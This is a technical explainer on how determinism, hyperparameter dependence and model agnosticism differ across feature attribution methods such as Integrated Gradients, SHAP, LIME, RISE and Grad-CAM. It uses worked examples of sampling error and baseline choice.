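# Determinism, Hyperparameter Dependence and Model Agnosticism in Choosing an Explanation Method

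## What the three attributes mean

Machine-learning models return outputs without reasons. A bank's model, for example, returns the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, but not why. Feature attribution methods supply part of the reason by scoring each input feature for its part in a single output. Many such methods exist, and they can give different scores for the same output, so users have to choose one. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proposes a list of attributes to guide the choice. Three of them concern how a method works: determinism is whether it gives the same answer every time, hyperparameter dependence is how far the answer depends on settings the user picks, and model agnosticism is how much access to the model it needs.

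### Models, attributions and gradients

A model is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a number. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of the same length as the input, in which each entry is the contribution of one input value to the output.

Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is below 50%, and its model gives one applicant 41%. The inputs are her income, her existing debt and her years in her current job. An attribution might assign −5 points to income, −19 to debt and +3 to years in the job. These scores add up to −21, the difference between her 41% and the 62% that the model gives some reference applicant. Not every method's scores add up in this way, but every method returns one score per feature. For an image, the features are pixels and the scores form a heatmap, so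 people who work with images speak of saliency methods and saliency maps. The user of an image classifier must also choose which class to explain, because the classifier has one output per class and the reasons for "greyhound" may differ from the reasons for "wolf".

Many methods use gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input value changes and the others stay fixed. For the applicant's income, it is approximately the change in the probability divided by the small change in income that caused it. In a linear model this is the coefficient on income, which is the same for every applicant. In a deep network the gradient differs from one input to the next and describes the model only near the input where it is computed. Backpropagation, the procedure also used to train such networks, computes the gradients for all input values in a single backward pass. It needs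 a differentiable model, one whose output varies smoothly enough for a rate of change to exist. The output of a model made of decision trees jumps from one value to another, so it has no useful gradient.

Even where a gradient exists, it can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero because a small change in the input doesn't change the output, although the output would have been 0 had the input been 0. Similarly, if an applicant has so much debt that slightly more or less would not change her score, the gradient on debt is zero, even though debt may well be why the bank refused her.

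### Eight methods in brief

Vanilla gradients is the simplest use of the idea. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of an image classifier's score for one class with respect to every pixel, then drew the magnitudes as a map. The brightest pixels are those where a small change affects the score most.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, image models whose layers slide small filters over the picture and so keep a rough record of where things are. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used the gradients at the last convolutional layer to weight its feature maps (the grids of filter responses) and kept the positive part of the weighted sum. On VGG and AlexNet, this gives a heatmap of only 14 by 14 cells, which software then upsamples (enlarges)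 to the size of the image.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, which handles the flat stretch in their example. The user supplies a baseline, a reference input such as a black image, and the method accumulates the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. In the one-input example, the line from a baseline of 0 crosses the slope, so the input gets credit for the whole change in output.

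SmoothGrad works on top of another explanation method. According to the chapter *Saliency Maps* in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, it adds random noise to several copies of the image, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. It does this because raw gradients fluctuate a great deal at small scales.

The remaining four methods change the input and record what happens to the output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used occlusion, moving a grey square over an image and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the same picture was still visible, the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball".

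RISE uses many random masks where occlusion uses one moving square, and it adds up the masks, weighting each by the model's confidence on the masked image. LIME randomly perturbs the input, trains a simple surrogate model to mimic the original near that input, and uses the surrogate's coefficients as the scores. SHAP gives each feature its Shapley value from game theory, which is the feature's contribution averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added. Three loan features can be added in six orders, but an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many orders to go through, so practical versions take a sample.

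### How Saliency Cards defines the attributes

A saliency card is a standard summary sheet for one explanation method, similar to the model cards that developers publish with trained models. To decide what to include, Boggust and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that propose saliency methods and 33 evaluations of such methods. They looked for recurring themes in the algorithms, the tests and the qualities that researchers said they wanted from an explanation, and identified ten attributes in three groups. The "methodology" group contains determinism, hyperparameter dependence, model agnosticism, the amount of computation required and "semantic directness", which is how easily one can state what a score represents. The "sensitivity" group covers whether the saliency map responds properly to changes in the input, the target label or the model. The "perceptibility" group covers what a person sees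 in the map. The researchers then tried out the cards in interviews with people who use or might use saliency methods.

**Determinism**, on their definition, means that a method always produces the same map for a given input, label and model. The definition should also hold the settings fixed, because otherwise Integrated Gradients would look random just because two users picked different baselines. A method is therefore deterministic if it draws nothing at random and so gives the same explanation whenever the model, input, target output and settings are the same. Randomness can be part of the algorithm, as with the masks in RISE, or enter through a setting, as when a user gives Integrated Gradients an image of random noise as a baseline. Fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws, makes a run of RISE repeatable but does not make RISE deterministic,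 since another seed would have given a different map.

**Hyperparameter dependence** is a method's sensitivity to the parameters that the user specifies. Boggust and colleagues illustrate it with X-rays. Users of Integrated Gradients commonly choose a baseline of all zeros, which is a black image. Pixels that are already black in the X-ray match this baseline, so they score zero even where black marks a fracture. MIT News' *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models* uses the same example of a harmful default. The method involves no randomness, so everyone who runs it on that X-ray with the black baseline gets the same misleading map.

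**Model agnosticism** comes in degrees, depending on how much access to the model a method requires. The most agnostic methods need only inputs and outputs, so they could explain a model available only through a web form. Gradient methods need a differentiable model and the ability to run a backward pass through it, and Grad-CAM also needs a convolutional layer. Grad-CAM is still more general than its predecessor, CAM, which worked only on networks of one design. Other classifiers had to be altered and retrained before CAM could explain them.

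### The table, and how far to trust it

The appendix to *Saliency Cards* compares eleven methods on the methodology attributes. It has rows for seven of the eight described above:

| Method | Determinism | Hyperparameter dependence | Model agnosticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients | Deterministic | None | Differentiable model with gradient access |
| Grad-CAM | Deterministic | Upsampling method; choice of convolutional layer (typically the last) | Differentiable model with gradient access and a convolutional layer |
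| Integrated Gradients | Deterministic unless the baseline is random | Baseline; parameters for approximating the integral | Differentiable model with gradient access |
| SmoothGrad | Non-deterministic (noise) | Noise parameters; number of samples to average | Applicable to any saliency method |
| RISE | Non-deterministic (masks) | Masking value; mask generation parameters | No requirements on the model |
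| LIME | Non-deterministic (perturbations) | Surrogate model and its parameters; perturbation parameters | No requirements on the model |
| SHAP | Non-deterministic (sampled sets of features) | Feature replacement values; form of the linear model; regularization parameter | No requirements on the model |

Boggust and colleagues took these entries from the papers that introduced the methods. Computational efficiency is the only methodology attribute they measured themselves. The entries are therefore claims about published algorithms, and a reader can check them by working through an algorithm or running it.

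Some of the table's entries already look shaky on a close reading. The SmoothGrad entry under model agnosticism is based on the technique's ability to wrap around any method, but SmoothGrad needs whatever access to the model the wrapped method needs. SmoothGrad over vanilla gradients, for example, requires gradients. The SHAP row covers more than one algorithm. It lists computing times of about a tenth of a second for GradientSHAP and about ten seconds for KernelSHAP, both on one standard-sized image. GradientSHAP uses gradients, so "no requirements on the model" can be true only of KernelSHAP.

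The entry "None" for vanilla gradients' hyperparameter dependence is accurate for the gradient itself but slightly understates the choices involved in making the map. Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the raw class score, kept the largest magnitude among the three colour channels at each pixel, and averaged the maps from ten cropped and reflected versions of each image. *Saliency Maps* notes that positive and negative values can also be shown separately. Two maps reported as "vanilla gradients" may therefore look rather different.

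The mismatch is larger for hyperparameter dependence. It is defined as how strongly the explanation reacts to the settings, but the table's column lists only which settings exist. A method with three settings that barely matter would therefore look worse in the table than a method with one setting that can drastically change the map. Only experiments that vary the settings can show how much each method depends on them.

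The table has no row for occlusion, but Zeiler and Fergus describe the method in enough detail to add one. It is deterministic when it covers part of the image with a plain grey square. Its hyperparameters are the size and colour of the square and the step by which it moves. It is model-agnostic because it needs only the model's output probability. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later variant that is not deterministic because it covers the image with patches of random pixel values.

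### Faithfulness is a separate question

None of the three attributes determines whether an explanation is right about the model, a property usually called faithfulness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines faithfulness as an explanation's ability to capture the model's true decision-making process. The paper gives the example of a loan applicant who needs a list of features without false positives, so that acting on the listed features changes the output. If the refused applicant paid off the debt that got −19 points and the output stayed at 41%, the explanation would be unfaithful, however reliably the software reproduced it.

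A method that returns a blank map for every input would get the best possible rating on all three attributes, even though it is useless. It uses no randomness, has no hyperparameters and never accesses the model.

Guided Backpropagation comes close to being a real example of this. It is a variant of vanilla gradients that follows only the paths through the network with positive gradients, and the *Saliency Cards* table lists it as deterministic unless the user combines it with a method that is not. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the model and the training data at all. According to *Saliency Maps*, vanilla gradients and Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed. A method that fails such a test behaves much like an edge detector, which traces the same strong changes of colour in a picture every time without using a model.

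Conversely, the scores from a method that samples can scatter around the correct values, so that any single run is a little off but the average of many runs is close.

Determinism is also easy to confuse with robustness, which Subhash and colleagues use to mean how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Determinism means that two runs on the same input give the same explanation. Vanilla gradients is deterministic, but it can still give quite different maps for two photographs that look identical to a person, because the gradient fluctuates so much between nearby inputs.

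Faithfulness is harder to establish than the attributes on the card, which is a practical reason to keep it separate. A person can tell from the algorithm whether a method draws random numbers, has settings or needs gradients. But if a map highlights something absurd, the method may have failed or the model may really rely on it, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could reliably tell these cases apart. Existing tests also disagree, so a method may pass one and fail another. Boggust and colleagues concluded that faithfulness is too broad a goal for evaluating a method and divided it into narrower attributes, most of them in the sensitivity group.

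Sometimes there may be no single right answer for a test to find. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, consider a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. Both inputs are 0 in the baseline, and they are 1 and 3 in the case to explain, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that equals 1, because as both inputs rise in proportion from the baseline, it is always the smaller one. Shapley values split the credit equally, because raising either input first changes nothing and raising the other then produces the whole change. Both calculations are exact, so the difference does not come from sampling. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

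## Where randomness enters an explanation

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are calculated exactly. Exact calculation often takes too much computation, so several popular methods estimate their scores from a random sample.

A small function makes the differences easy to follow:

f(x) = x₁·x₂ + 0.6·x₃

The case to explain is x = (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1.6. A feature counts as absent when its value is 0. Features 1 and 2 contribute only when both are present, while feature 3 contributes 0.6 regardless of the other features.

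### Methods that draw nothing

Vanilla gradients has no random step. Its map is ∂S(x)/∂x, where S(x) is the score of the class to explain. The gradient of the example function is (x₂, x₁, 0.6), so every run at this input returns (1, 1, 0.6).

Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline x′ scores feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points on the line from the baseline to the input. With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the gradient on feature 1 is α at a fraction α of the way along, and its average over the whole line is 0.5. The exact scores are therefore 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. If the software takes only ten steps and evaluates the gradient at the end of each, it averages 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0 and gets 0.55 for each of the first two features. Rerunning it gives the same result, so the error has to be found another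 way, such as by adding up the scores, which total 1.7 when the output changed by only 1.6.

Grad-CAM weights, adds up and enlarges its feature maps by fixed rules, so it involves no chance either.

Occlusion is deterministic even though it is a black-box method, meaning it needs only the model's outputs. It sets each feature of the example to 0 in turn, which lowers the output by 1, 1 and 0.6. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used it on images of 224 by 224 pixels, with a 64 by 64 window that moved 8 pixels at a time. That gives 21 positions in each direction, so each image takes the same 441 model calls every time. But occlusion hides only one region at a time. If a model returned the larger of x₁ and x₂, and both had the same positive value, hiding either one would change nothing and both would score zero. The other black-box methods avoid this by trying combinations of features,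 but there are usually too many combinations to try them all.

The exact Shapley value does try them all. With d features, it is

φᵢ = Σ [s!·(d − s − 1)!/d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, s is the size of S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the example there are only six orders, and one can write down how much the output rises as each feature joins:

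| Order of adding | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Whichever of features 1 and 2 is added later completes the product and is credited with the full 1. Calculating over every order, or equivalently over all eight subsets, gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 each time. Boggust and colleagues call SHAP "non-deterministic", which is therefore true only of the versions that use sampling.

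### Methods that draw a sample

**SmoothGrad** averages the maps of n noisy copies of the input. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, define it as

(1/n) · Σₖ ∂S(x + εₖ)/∂x

where εₖ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each copy takes 150,528 random numbers, one per colour value. They estimate a fixed quantity, the average gradient in the neighbourhood of x, which is too expensive to compute directly in so many dimensions. In the example, feature 1's gradient is x₂, so its score is 1 plus the average of n noise values. Feature 3 scores exactly 0.6 in every run because its gradient is the same everywhere.

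**RISE** scores a pixel by the model's average confidence over the masked images in which that pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues estimate this from N masks m₁ to m_N as

score(p) ≈ [1/(N·E[m])] · Σₖ f(I ⊙ mₖ) · mₖ(p)

where I ⊙ mₖ is the image multiplied by mask k, mₖ(p) is the mask's value at pixel p, and E[m] is the average mask value. To make a mask, RISE fills a grid of 7 by 7 cells with random zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to slightly more than the image's size, and crops it at a random offset. The grid alone has 2⁴⁹ possible patterns, about 560 trillion, of which Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another. Masking each pixel independently would have made the number of patterns far larger still, and could have confused the classifier with pixel-level changes.

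The formula divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel, but the actual number varies by chance. Even a model that gave the same confidence to every masked image would get a slightly uneven map, because some pixels happen to be visible more often than others. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are sometimes noisy because they used too few masks, especially when objects differ in size.

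**LIME** fits its surrogate model, g, to the outputs of the original model, f. For images, the features are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, choose the linear g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

over a set of random samples. Each sample z is a version of the input with some features removed, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which remain. To create one, LIME draws how many features to keep and then which. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the sample gets further from the input, and Ω(g) limits how many features the explanation may use. (For tables of numbers, the usual software perturbs the values with normally distributed noise.) Their timing example for a random forest used 5,000 samples.

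Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights samples by their proximity to the instance being explained. The weights keep distant samples from distorting the fit, but those samples then contribute little information, so 5,000 weighted samples can be only as informative as a much smaller number of equally weighted ones. LIME also selects a few features before it fits their coefficients, so a small numerical difference can remove a feature from the explanation.

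**SHAP** has two places where chance can enter. Permutation SHAP draws random orders and averages the rises in output, as in the table. Kernel SHAP draws subsets and fits a linear regression to the model's outputs on them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that if each subset of size s has the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size, then the coefficients of a regression on all subsets are exactly the Shapley values. Both versions also need a value for v(S), and most models can't run with inputs missing. SHAP therefore fills the absent features with values from background rows and averages the outputs. If the software picks those rows at random, the scores vary with them, and a change in the population behind the rows also changes what the scores mean.

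*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 100 background rows and up to 1,024 feature subsets per explanation, so explaining one person's loan decision took up to 102,400 model evaluations. Three of its four data sets had ten features or fewer, and therefore at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets. Kernel SHAP could cover all of them, so only the draw of background rows could still change the scores between runs on the same model.

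### How large the sampling error is

The average of n independent draws has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of a single draw. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many draws and model calls. This rule applies directly to SmoothGrad, RISE and Permutation SHAP because they are plain averages. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's average converges on its expected value. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their SmoothGrad maps beyond 50 noisy copies, but they judged this by eye, and going from 50 copies to 200 would still halve the remaining error.

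Kernel SHAP and LIME are regressions, but the same rate holds once the sample is reasonably large. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved this for Kernel SHAP and checked it on a function of four features. They ran the estimator 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes from 256 to 65,536, each four times the last. The spread of the scores fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, and their formula for the spread was already accurate at 256. For LIME, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) and *GLIME* (2023) give sample sizes that guarantee a given error. Both sizes grow with one over the error squared, and they also grow very fast with the number of features d, by a factor of d⁷ in one theorem and d⁵·2⁴ᵈ in the other. LIME may need far fewer samples than these, so the theorems are a better guide to how the error shrinks than to how many samples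 to use.

Sampling error matters most when it changes a ranking. Suppose Permutation SHAP draws ten random orders for the example. Feature 3 gets 0.6 in every order, so its score has no sampling error. Each order gives 1 to either feature 1 or feature 2, with equal probability, so each has an expected score of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5/√10, or about 0.16. That error is larger than the 0.1 gap to feature 3, so either feature can rank above it by chance.

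Feature 3 loses first place when one of the other two features receives the 1 in at least seven of the ten orders, and so scores at least 0.7. This happens in 352 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten tosses, or about 34%. Another 420 sequences split six to four, which ties feature 3 for first at 0.6. The remaining 252, about a quarter, correctly put feature 3 alone in first place. With 100 orders the standard error falls to 0.05, and feature 3 loses first place only if another feature receives the 1 in at least 61 orders, which happens in about 3.5% of runs. With 400 orders, it loses first place in fewer than one run in 10,000.

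Features 1 and 2 have equal true scores, so more sampling never settles their order. Unless their estimated scores tie, one ranks higher by chance. A ranked list without error bars will make that order look like a real difference.

### Seeds, hardware and hosted models

Fixing the seed makes a sampled explanation repeatable but no more accurate. Suppose a seed gives a seven-to-three split in the example. SHAP then returns 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6 on every run, and two of these scores are still off by 0.2. A fixed seed is useful for debugging and for audits, where someone has to reproduce an old result. But it hides the one easy sign of sampling error, a different result on a second run. It also lets a user try several seeds and keep the explanation they like best.

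The seed must also control every random step. Hwang and colleagues varied the seed for background rows in their experiments and found that when Kernel SHAP sampled subsets, its own seed did not control which ones it drew.

Some variation comes from outside the explanation method. Computers round after every addition, so the order of adding can affect the result. For example, in standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 and (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, which may finish in a different order each time unless the software forces a fixed one. The resulting differences usually affect only the last digits, but they can still swap the ranks of two features with nearly equal scores, and they affect vanilla gradients as much as SHAP. A programmer can cause much larger differences by leaving on dropout, which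 randomly switches off units of a network during training.

A hosted model, one that users reach only through a provider's interface, is harder to control. The provider may update the model without changing its name, spread requests over different machines or round the probabilities it returns. An update does not make the explanation method non-deterministic, because determinism is defined for a fixed model, but to the user the effect looks the same. Sending the same input ten times and comparing the outputs is a quick way to check whether the model itself varies.

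### Replacements and what each one gives up

**Full enumeration** removes the random draw of subsets or orders by using all of them. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, from 1,024 for 10 features to 65,536 for 16 and more than a billion for 30, and the model has to run on every background row for each subset. Full enumeration is the obvious choice for the loan applicant with three features because it needs only 8 model values, while even ten random orders would need more unless the software reused repeated values. The choice of background rows can still be random, so a fully deterministic run also needs a fixed background, such as the whole training set. Compressing the background into a few cluster averages takes less computation and reduces the variation, but Hwang and colleagues found that the resulting scores could be far from those computed with the full training data.

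**TreeSHAP** uses the structure of decision trees to avoid the exponential computation. Lundberg and colleagues developed it after the original SHAP paper, which already had a shortcut for linear models (the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average). To find v(S) for one tree, TreeSHAP starts at the root and works down. At a split on a feature in S, it follows the branch that matches the applicant's value. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. If 30% of the rows had high debt, and the tree predicts a 40% chance of repaying for high debt and 70% for low debt, its prediction with debt absent is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 70, or 61%.

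Doing this separately for each subset would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP instead tracks how much weight the subsets of each size send down each branch, and handles all the subsets in one pass. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. The Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of the models' Shapley values, so the scores for an ensemble are the totals over its trees.

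TreeSHAP works only on trees and needs access to their internals. Its scores also usually differ from those of Kernel and Permutation SHAP, according to Mayer and Wüthrich, because TreeSHAP estimates the output conditional on the features that are present, while the sampling versions usually fill in absent features without regard to the present ones. For instance, in a tree that splits on debt first, TreeSHAP calculates the shares at a later split on income only from applicants who took the same branch on debt.

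**Paired sampling** still draws orders at random, but it uses each order together with its reverse so that the randomness cancels. In the example, one pair gives the exact answer. Reversing an order swaps which of the two features comes first, so each gets the 1 once and averages 0.5. This matches the Shapley value, which splits a joint contribution of two features equally between them. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that one pair is exact for any model whose features interact at most two at a time, whichever order is drawn.

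With three-way interactions, a single pair made up of one feature ordering and its reverse may not give exact Shapley values. For x₁·x₂·x₃, the order 1, 2, 3 gives all the credit to feature 3, and its reverse gives it all to feature 1. The averages are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, but each feature's Shapley value is 1/3. In one of Mayer and Wüthrich's own examples, a single pair gives a feature a score of 1.48 when its true score is 0.60. If the scores change from one pair to another, the model has interactions of more than two features.

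Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, apply the idea to subsets by pairing each one with its complement, the set of all the other features. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains why this helps so often: paired Kernel SHAP returns the same scores as a paired regression that also has a term for every two-way interaction, without fitting those terms. But pairing does not always help. Covert and Lee could guarantee an improvement for the same number of model calls only for models that satisfy a condition on how the outputs for a subset and its complement vary together. Mayer and Wüthrich's guarantee is more general, but it compares n pairs with n single subsets, so the pairs use twice as many model calls. Experiments in *Adalina* (2026) show that pairing can increase the error of a related family of estimators when such a condition fails. Covert and Lee also estimate the remaining error during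 the run, so the software can stop when it is small enough and report error bars.

**Deterministic LIME** replaces LIME's random samples with training data. *DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) sorts the training rows into clusters by repeatedly merging the most similar groups. To explain a new case, it finds the nearest training row and fits a linear regression to all the rows in that row's cluster. No step is random, so ten runs necessarily gave identical explanations.

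Zafar and Khan's deterministic method uses a smaller and coarser sample than LIME does. One of their medical data sets had 20 features and 80 usable patients, 64 of whom were available for training. The method split them into two clusters, so the regression for a given patient had on average about 32 rows, where LIME would have had 5,000 samples. With two clusters, the larger one always holds at least half of the training rows, so calling its explanations "local" is a stretch. The method also requires the training data, which LIME does not strictly require. Zafar and Khan note that the explanations can differ from LIME's and that the number of rows may affect their accuracy.

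**S-LIME** (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) keeps LIME's random sampling but uses a statistical test to decide how many samples a stable explanation needs. The test is based on the central limit theorem, the result behind the square-root rule. This makes the running time hard to predict. Other things being equal, telling apart two features whose scores differ by 0.1 takes roughly 100 times as many samples as it would if they differed by 1. If the scores are tied, like those of features 1 and 2 in the example, no number of samples is enough, so the software needs an upper limit.

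## Settings that change what is computed

The sample sizes discussed so far are numerical settings. Using more noisy copies, masks or orders brings the scores closer to a fixed target, and the only reason to stop is limited computing time. A definitional setting changes the target itself. With unlimited computing time, a user could raise every numerical setting as high as it goes but would still have to choose the definitional ones.

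SmoothGrad has one setting of each kind. The number of noisy copies affects how precisely the score is estimated, while the standard deviation σ of the noise changes what is estimated. For the earlier one-input network, f(x) = min(x, 1), the gradient at x = 2 is 0. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at noisy copies of this input, and the gradient is 1 for copies that fall below 1 and 0 for the rest. When σ is 0.5, about 2% of the copies fall below 1, so the score settles near 0.02 as copies are added. When σ is 2, about 31% do, and the score settles near 0.31. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that SmoothGrad estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. A user who raises σ to get a cleaner map is therefore also explaining a smoother model.

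"Interpolation" in a list of settings can mean two unrelated things. In Integrated Gradients, it means the series of inputs between the baseline and the actual input, all of which go through the model. In Grad-CAM, it means upsampling, which fills in pixels between the cells of a finished heatmap without running the model again.

### Integrated Gradients: baseline, path and steps

Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's distance from the baseline x′ by its average gradient on the line to the input. At any point on that line, the gradients times the distances, added up over all features, give the rate at which the output changes with the fraction of the way covered. Accumulating that rate from the baseline to the input gives the whole change in output, so

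Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It is the reason that adding up the scores can expose an error.

For f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2, the gradient is 1 on the part of the line below 1 and 0 on the rest. Three baselines give three scores:

| Baseline | Distance to the input | Average gradient | Score | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
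| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |

All three scores are exact and pass the completeness check. They differ because an input's importance is defined only relative to a baseline.

The completeness check does reveal the error from using too few steps. With a baseline of 0 and five steps, software that takes the gradient at the end of each step evaluates it at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 0.8 instead of 1. The score rises to 0.96 with 25 steps and 0.99 with 101. With a single step, the only point is the input itself, and the score is 0. Sarpong and Commey note that one step from a zero baseline is the same calculation as gradient × input, which is a separate method.

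Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps of integrated gradients are usually enough to bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct total, which is the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear, and they advise users to add steps whenever the sum isn't close to that difference.

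Integrated gradients scores can add up to the change in output and still be individually wrong, because their errors can cancel. For f = x₁² − x₂², with both inputs at 1 and both baselines at 0, the exact scores are 1 and −1. Using ten steps and taking the gradient at the end of each gives 1.1 and −1.1, which still add up to 0, the change in output. A better test is to double the number of steps and check whether any score changes.

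Completeness does not help in choosing a baseline. In the function f = x₁·x₂ + 0.6·x₃ from the previous section, a baseline of (0, 0, 0) gives scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. A baseline of (1, 0, 0) gives 0, 1 and 0.6, because feature 1 no longer differs from its baseline and feature 2 accounts for the whole change in the product. The top feature changes from 3 to 2, but both sets of scores add up to 1.6 because the output is 0 at both baselines.

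Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's output is near zero, so that the explanation's scores divide up the output itself. They also say the baseline should contain no signal. An attacker can alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly until the classifier's score for "elephant" is zero, but using that photograph as the baseline would leave traces of a microscope in the explanation. For photographs they suggest a black image, although they note that an image of pure noise also contains no signal.

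In the X-ray case of Boggust and colleagues, a black baseline gives no credit to the black pixels that show the fracture. Sarpong and Commey go further and call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images, preferring a blurred copy of the image or the average training image. These alternatives have the same problem with other pixels. A uniform grey baseline gives no credit to pixels of that grey, and a blurred copy gives almost none to a clear sky, which looks the same blurred or sharp.

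Averaging the scores over many baselines avoids depending on one colour. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives that the scores then add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. In the one-input example, averaging over the three baselines in the table gives a score of 1. The user still has to choose the baselines.

The path is also part of the definition. For x₁·x₂, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, the straight line splits the credit equally. Raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₂ the full 1, as in a single Shapley ordering. Both paths satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines. That is a good argument for making it the default. However, halfway from a black baseline the model receives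 the photograph at half brightness, and closer to the baseline it receives images unlike any in its training data, where nothing constrains its gradients. Sarpong and Commey describe variants that bend the path to avoid such images or replace it with a sequence from blurred to sharp. Changing the path usually changes how the credit is split, so these variants compute different scores and should not count as more accurate versions of the same ones.

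### Grad-CAM: the layer, the averaging and the enlargement

Grad-CAM takes five steps:

1. Run the network on the image. Keep the feature maps A₁, A₂, … of the chosen layer and the raw score S of the class. The raw score, or logit, is the value before softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities.
2. Run the backward pass as far as that layer, which gives the gradient ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) at every cell (i, j) of every map.
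3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each map to get one weight per map: wₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Add up the weighted maps and keep the positive part: L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j)).
5. Enlarge L to the size of the image.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values from their maps because those cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without this step, the maps sometimes extended beyond the object and located it less well.

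**The layer** determines what a bright cell means. In a late layer, filters respond to features such as object parts, and each cell summarizes a large area of the image, so a bright cell marks a region with features typical of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because the fully connected layers after it discard spatial information. In an early layer, the cells are small and the filters respond to simple patterns such as edges. The map is sharper, but an edge filter responds to both the dog and the fence behind it, and step 3 gives that filter one weight for the whole image. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps became much worse at separating classes as they moved to earlier layers of a ResNet. An early-layer map is therefore a poor way to get a sharper version of a late-layer one.

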